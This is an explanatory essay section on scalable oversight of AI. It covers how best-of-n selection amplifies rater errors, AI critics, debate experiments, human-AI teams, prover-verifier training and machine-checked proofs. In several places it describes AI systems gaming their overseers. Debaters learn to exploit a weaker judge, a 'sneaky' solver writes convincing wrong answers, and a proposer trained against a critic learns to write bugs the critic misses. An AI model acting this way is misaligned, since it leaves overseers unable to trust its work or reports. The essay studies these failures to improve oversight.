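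Rare answers can dominate because choosing the best of many candidates strongly favours the highest-scoring ones. Shapira and colleagues show that if an answer scores higher than a share $u$ of the answers the model might write, picking the best of $n$ multiplies its chance of being returned by $n\,u^{n-1}$ (ignoring ties). With 16 candidates, an answer that beats 99% of the others becomes about 14 times as likely, one that beats 90% becomes about three times as likely, and an average one almost never wins. The rater's accuracy on the few answers she likes best therefore matters more than her overall accuracy. The formula for choosing drones left this out because it assumed that her errors followed a bell curve and that nobody exploited them.

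The harm in the example depends on her preferring some wrong answers to right ones. If she scored the convincing wrong answers 8, the same as the right ones, and the chatbot broke ties at random, its accuracy would climb to 92% (55 out of 60) and stay there with further selection, though she would miss every remaining mistake. A rater who overlooks errors therefore limits how good the system can get, while one who is drawn to certain errors can eventually make it worse than it was at the start. Raters who like to see a chatbot agree with the user are drawn to errors whenever the user is wrong.

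### Improvement from flawed ratings

Optimists about human feedback can point to the first half of the table. Imperfect ratings can still improve a system, and most systems start with plenty of mistakes that anyone can see. In the repaired version of the 2024 experiment, accuracy rose by 23 percentage points even though the reward model had learned from the flawed preferences of ordinary chatbot users. For most of the questions that Shapira and colleagues tested, selecting by reward made the model more likely to correct the user. Rating errors can also average out over thousands of comparisons, as long as they don't all point the same way.

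Developers can also stop training early. The penalty for moving away from the original model limits how hard training pushes for reward, much as choosing from four answers rather than 64 does. It is hard to know when to stop, because the ratings don't show when the peak has passed.

In an extreme example, Wu flipped half of the labels at random before training a reward model. The model's scores for its picks kept rising as the number of candidates grew from one to 64, but a second reward model, trained on the original labels, scored those picks no higher than random ones.

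Finding the peak requires a measure of quality that is independent of the ratings. Wen and colleagues had one because other people had already answered their questions with no time limit. A company can do something similar by paying experts to thoroughly check a small sample of its chatbot's answers, and stop training when the sampled answers get worse while the ratings improve. But in the research that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, the experts may miss the same errors as everyone else.

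## Judging with help: AI critics, debates and machine-checked proofs

Even experts with plenty of time may miss the errors that an AI system has learned to make. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike expects AI systems to help people judge other AI systems' work. They could point out its flaws, argue about it in front of a human judge, or prove that it does what someone asked for.

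### Checking a flaw that someone else found

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a program ChatGPT wrote that was supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir". The program checked that each file's location began with those characters. An AI critic objected that somebody could get round the check by giving another folder a similar name. A reviewer could easily miss this on her own, but once she has read the objection, she can confirm it in seconds, because "/safedir-private" also begins with "/safedir".

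Leike's plan relies on the difference between a proposer, who has to get everything right, and a judge with a good critic, who only has to confirm one mistake. People can train the critic with RLHF by rating its objections, which should be easier than rating the original work. The critic then helps them judge harder work, including the work of better critics. Leike calls this recursive reward modelling. He expects it to work for long enough to supervise a lot of alignment research, but not indefinitely.

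Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, explain the idea with complexity theory. In an NP problem, the claim is that some answer $y$ exists that passes a quick check. With a critic, people can judge a harder kind of claim:

$$\exists y\ \forall z:\ \text{objection } z \text{ to answer } y \text{ fails}$$

In words, there is an answer to which no objection succeeds. Nobody could check every objection, but a person may be able to judge the best one a critic can find. For example, to check alone whether a chess move forces a win, you would have to consider every reply. If a perfect opponent plays the best reply each time, you only have to watch one game.

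The opponent has to be able to find the best reply, though, and then has to play it. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could sometimes identify a poor answer without being able to explain what was wrong with it. Leike's rule for such cases is to reject whatever nobody can justify. For example, if a program works only when a certain huge number is prime, and the AI system that wrote it offers no evidence that the number is prime, people should reject the program. He accepts that this would reject some good work too.

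### Critics for summaries and programs

In the 2022 study, Saunders and colleagues asked people to find as many flaws as they could in short summaries of one aspect of a longer text, such as a story's setting. Everyone could read the longer text, and some people also saw up to eight objections written by an AI model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. People with this help found about 50% more flaws than those without it.

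People might have accepted false objections, so the researchers had other people write summaries, each with a deliberate hidden flaw. The writers then judged whether each objection to their summary was valid.

| | Without AI critiques | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written summaries in which people found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of those summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Deliberate flaws that people found | 27% | 45% |
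| Objections that the summary's writer thought valid | 73% | 71% |

So the extra objections were about as sound as the ones people raised alone. But people with help still missed more than half of the deliberate flaws, and most of the additional flaws they found were minor.

McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, then trained a critic called CriticGPT to find them. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python programming experience, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each program and could run the code. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the bugs than these reviewers did.

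This test favoured CriticGPT, which had trained on bugs of the same kind. The researchers also tried it on mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own and a person had already noticed. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time.

Critics can also find problems in work that people have already approved. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", mostly on subjects other than code. When it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique and marked it down substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critique, second contractors marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of that gap comes from selection, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to.

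The critics also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's reviews removed some of the false objections while catching a similar number of real bugs. They often deleted its comments but seldom added their own.

### Finding more flaws without choosing better

An overseer ultimately wants to know which answer to accept. When researchers measured that directly, the critics helped much less.

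Saunders and colleagues had first tried giving people AI critiques while they compared two summaries. Critiques written by people made the comparisons more accurate, but the improvement from AI critiques was small enough to be due to chance, so the researchers dropped the experiment.

McAleese and colleagues gave contractors two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed all its tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which was which and couldn't run the code. AI critiques of both solutions made no significant difference. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about his time at OpenAI, called the result a "resounding 'maybe'". The researchers suspect the test was unfair to the critic, because they had generated a large number of solutions to find pairs that people would struggle with but ran the critic only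 once on each solution.

A worked example shows another way in which critics can help less than expected. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 programs have a serious bug, and a critic objects to 90% of the faulty programs and 30% of the sound ones:

| | Critic objects | Critic finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound programs | 270 | 630 | 900 |

Three-quarters of the objections are false alarms. If the reviewer can tell which ones are real, she catches 90 of the 100 faulty programs and keeps every sound one. Otherwise, she must either approve many faulty programs or reject 270 sound ones. The critic leaves her fewer programs to check, but she still has to be able to judge each objection.

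The ten faulty programs that the critic missed are a separate problem. They make up only about 1.6% of the programs it didn't object to, which is reassuring if the bugs are accidents, but much less so if the proposer has trained against this critic, because it would then have learned to write bugs that the critic misses. And if people trained the critic by rating its objections, it may have learned to make objections that are convincing rather than correct, just as chatbots can learn to give convincing answers.

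### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

An invented objection is easier to catch if someone has a reason to contest it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Each system gains by exposing the other's errors, so the hope is that the truth will be easier to defend than a lie.

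In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this on questions about science-fiction stories. Human judges saw a question and two possible answers, but not the story. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, which had the story, argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They could quote from the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text, so the judges could tell which quotations were real.

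The researchers compared debate to advice from a single AI, which they assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

| What the judge had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% |
| One AI adviser | 78% |
| A debate between two AI systems | 88% |

In an earlier study, people who could read the stories got 89% of such questions right, although Khan and colleagues chose somewhat easier ones. Debate therefore made up for most of what the judges lost by not having the text. When judges were at least 75% confident, they were right 94% of the time. In debates where they only read the transcript, they were that confident on about two-thirds of the questions. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference.

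One fear is that AI systems will learn to win approval with convincing mistakes. In experiments with AI judges, Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive, for example by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the judges more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. Making a single adviser more persuasive made the judges less accurate. So selecting for approval may do less harm when an opponent can challenge every claim.

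However, the experiment suited debate, because the story contained the evidence that settled each question and a short quotation could convey it. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a plot in which it was right. When judges went wrong, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had picked poor quotations. The models' training had also encouraged honesty, so the study doesn't show what a debater whose aim was to deceive would do.

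### Debates with nothing to quote

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate without a story or other source text, and without verified quotations. Members of the public judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or had only explored the idea. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the subject.

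Judges answered a question, read a debate of up to 600 words, and answered again. The share who answered correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who questioned a single AI adviser instead, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates and 80 consulted an adviser. With groups that small, the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance. Some judges probably guessed both times, which would have moved a group that started below 50% closer to 50%. Debate seems to have corrected some false beliefs, but accuracy remained far below the 88% that judges reached with verified quotations.

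Combining several people's votes after they had read the debate worked better, raising accuracy from 43% to 63%, or from 46% to 65% when more confident people's votes counted for more. Discussing the debate in a group brought no further improvement. More confident judgments were also more likely to be right here, unlike in the health insurance experiments. Across the debate and group conditions, 61% of all judgments were right, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only about a quarter of judgments were that confident.

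Replacing the people with weaker AI judges gave mixed results. When the researchers didn't give the models false beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Groups of AI judges that had to reach agreement did worse than groups that just voted. In groups made up of copies of one model, a lone judge with the right answer gave in more often than a lone judge with the wrong one.

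Carro and colleagues also describe other recent experiments. In one, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In another, training models through debate with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A third provided the first evidence that models trained through debate exploit flaws in their reward less than models given ordinary training on AI feedback.

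### Checking an adviser that is usually right

Most debate experiments compare debate with an adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time. Real chatbots are right much more often, so accepting their answers is a harder baseline to beat. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, truthfully told people that an AI model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and tested whether people could do better than by always accepting its answers.

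In the first study, 192 people answered two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. People got 55% right on their own and 71% right after talking to an old OpenAI model. They would have done better still by copying the model's first answers, 75% of which were right.

Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. They followed the model less closely and were right more often when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference could be due to chance.

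The second study gave people far better conditions. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of the freelancers also received a list GPT-4 had written of points to research when testing its answer. Experts confirmed that whenever GPT-4 was wrong, at least one item on the list seemed likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

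GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. People with the list scored 73% and people without it 74%. The list made no significant difference overall, though people who had it did slightly worse in the first of two rounds. People spent about 16 hours each on research and did no better than if they had accepted every answer. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones.

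An influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues had been more encouraging, because people who talked to a model did better than both the model and people working alone. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests that part of the success came simply from people answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy beats the model only while people can correctly answer some questions that the model gets wrong.

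### When a person and an AI do worse than one of them alone

The pattern extends beyond chatbots. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in which people worked with AI systems. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combinations did worse at making decisions but better at creating content. They tended to do better than either one alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

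Simple arithmetic helps explain why. Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 75 right. A person then changes ten of its answers. If six of those ten were mistakes, she fixes six and spoils four, so the score rises to 77. Now suppose a better system gets 98 right, making only two mistakes. If she again changes ten answers, she spoils at least eight, and the score falls to 92 or lower. She may be as good at spotting errors as before, but as the system improves, she has to be much more selective about which answers she changes.

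Accepting or rejecting an AI system's proposal is a decision, so the meta-analysis is evidence against the idea that adding a human judge will automatically improve the results. It also challenges Leike's expectation that people with AI help will have an advantage over AI systems of similar ability.

But the average is less discouraging than it sounds, because a person working with an AI can do worse than the better of the two and still do better than the person would have done alone. Most of the experiments are also several years old, and those from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. The people who fought simulated wildfires did slightly better than the AI agent that shortlisted their moves.

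Accuracy may also be the wrong measure for oversight. If a person changes ten of the better system's answers in a quiz, catching both of its mistakes but spoiling eight good answers, she lowers the score. But suppose the answers are pieces of software, each of the eight unnecessary changes causes an afternoon's delay, and one of the two mistakes would have exposed every customer's medical records. The company should then be glad of her caution. A person can also hardly defer to the AI system if her job is to find out whether it deserves trust.

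The gains in creative work suggest letting people do more than approve or reject proposals. A baker who likes a logo's lettering but not its colour can change the colour, which gives the AI system information it didn't have. If she can only accept or reject the logo, most of that information is lost.

### Training a model to write answers that people can check

Critics and debates give the judge extra text to read. Leike's 2024 talk describes an experiment that instead made the original answers easier to judge. It used three models on simple mathematics problems: an honest solver that tried to give a right answer, a "sneaky" solver that tried to give a wrong one that looked right, and a small model that tried to tell them apart. Both solvers earned reward for convincing the small model.

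People then had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. As this training went on, they became more accurate and took less time. When the researchers trained a solver only to be correct, people became worse at judging its solutions.

The honest solver's answers became clearer, but it solved far fewer problems than it could have if trained for correctness alone. Leike suggests letting a model first solve a problem in its own way and then write a readable solution, though his team hadn't tried this. The problems were also so easy that people got them wrong only under a strict time limit.

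### Proofs that nobody has to read

A machine-checked proof goes further, because no person has to follow the argument. In formal verification, someone states exactly what a program must do, then writes a proof that the program does it. A small piece of software called a proof checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones. In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann argues that this makes writing proofs an excellent job for language models. If a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

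Until recently, formal verification was too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Claude also fixed bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years.

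The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That is roughly 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions. No reviewer could read them, but none has to because a machine checks the proofs.

The libraries came from a Google project that runs test programs on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to look for crashes. Such tests can reveal bugs but can't show that none remain, since there are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ possible inputs of up to 64 megabytes. A proof covers every input, so it can confirm that no flaw of a given kind remains, as long as somebody can define that kind of flaw exactly. That confirmation was the hard part in the discussion of Wentworth's program that halts.

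### Does the statement say what you wanted?

The checker confirms only that the proof establishes the statement. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that for every input under 64 megabytes, the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check programmers have written into the code). A memory error happens when a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, which attackers can often exploit.

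This guarantee is valuable but narrow. It is limited to 239 test programs, so it doesn't cover the parts of a library that those programs don't use. It also holds only if the chip and the operating system behave as they do in the mathematical model. Above all, it doesn't require the library to work correctly. A program that ignored its input and stopped immediately would satisfy the guarantee, and so would one that opened a compressed file and returned the wrong contents.

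Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with errors of this kind. A logic bug breaks an unwritten rule about how the software should work, and it rarely causes a failure that automatic tools can detect. For example, an online shop might show you another customer's order if you change one digit in the web address. Nothing crashes, and although the shop's owner would be horrified, she may never have written down a rule against it. Anthropic tried four ways of finding logic bugs with language models, and the simplest ones worked best.

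So a person still has to decide what the software should do and whether the formal statement captures it. That is specifying, and it can go wrong in the same way as a reward function. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list $a$ of $n$ numbers into a new list $b$, and asks for a proof that

$$b_1 \le b_2 \le \dots \le b_n$$

A program that returns $n$ zeros meets this condition whatever list it receives. She also has to require that $b$ contains exactly the same numbers as $a$, with the same repetitions. If she left this out, the checker would not detect the omission.

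Sometimes people have already done most of the specifying. In Anthropic's project, software turned the existing tests into formal statements, so nobody had to write new ones for each library. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression method, follows its published standard. Someone still has to check that the formal version of such a standard matches the English one.

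Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a way to specify many tasks at once. To have an AI system translate programs from one language to another, people write a single generator that produces the specification for each translation, so the human work stays the same however many programs the system translates. This approach suits translation because the original program already defines what the new one should do. But a mistake in the generator could affect every translation, so the generator deserves far more scrutiny than any single translation.

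Many goals don't have an original to copy or a standard to follow. Nobody can write a formal statement that picks out a good logo, or a piece of alignment research that people can trust. When a goal is partly formal, judging can still help people specify what they want. An AI system could show the developer the most useless program that meets her condition for sorting. When she sees that it outputs a row of zeros, she'll know to add that the output must contain the same items as the input.
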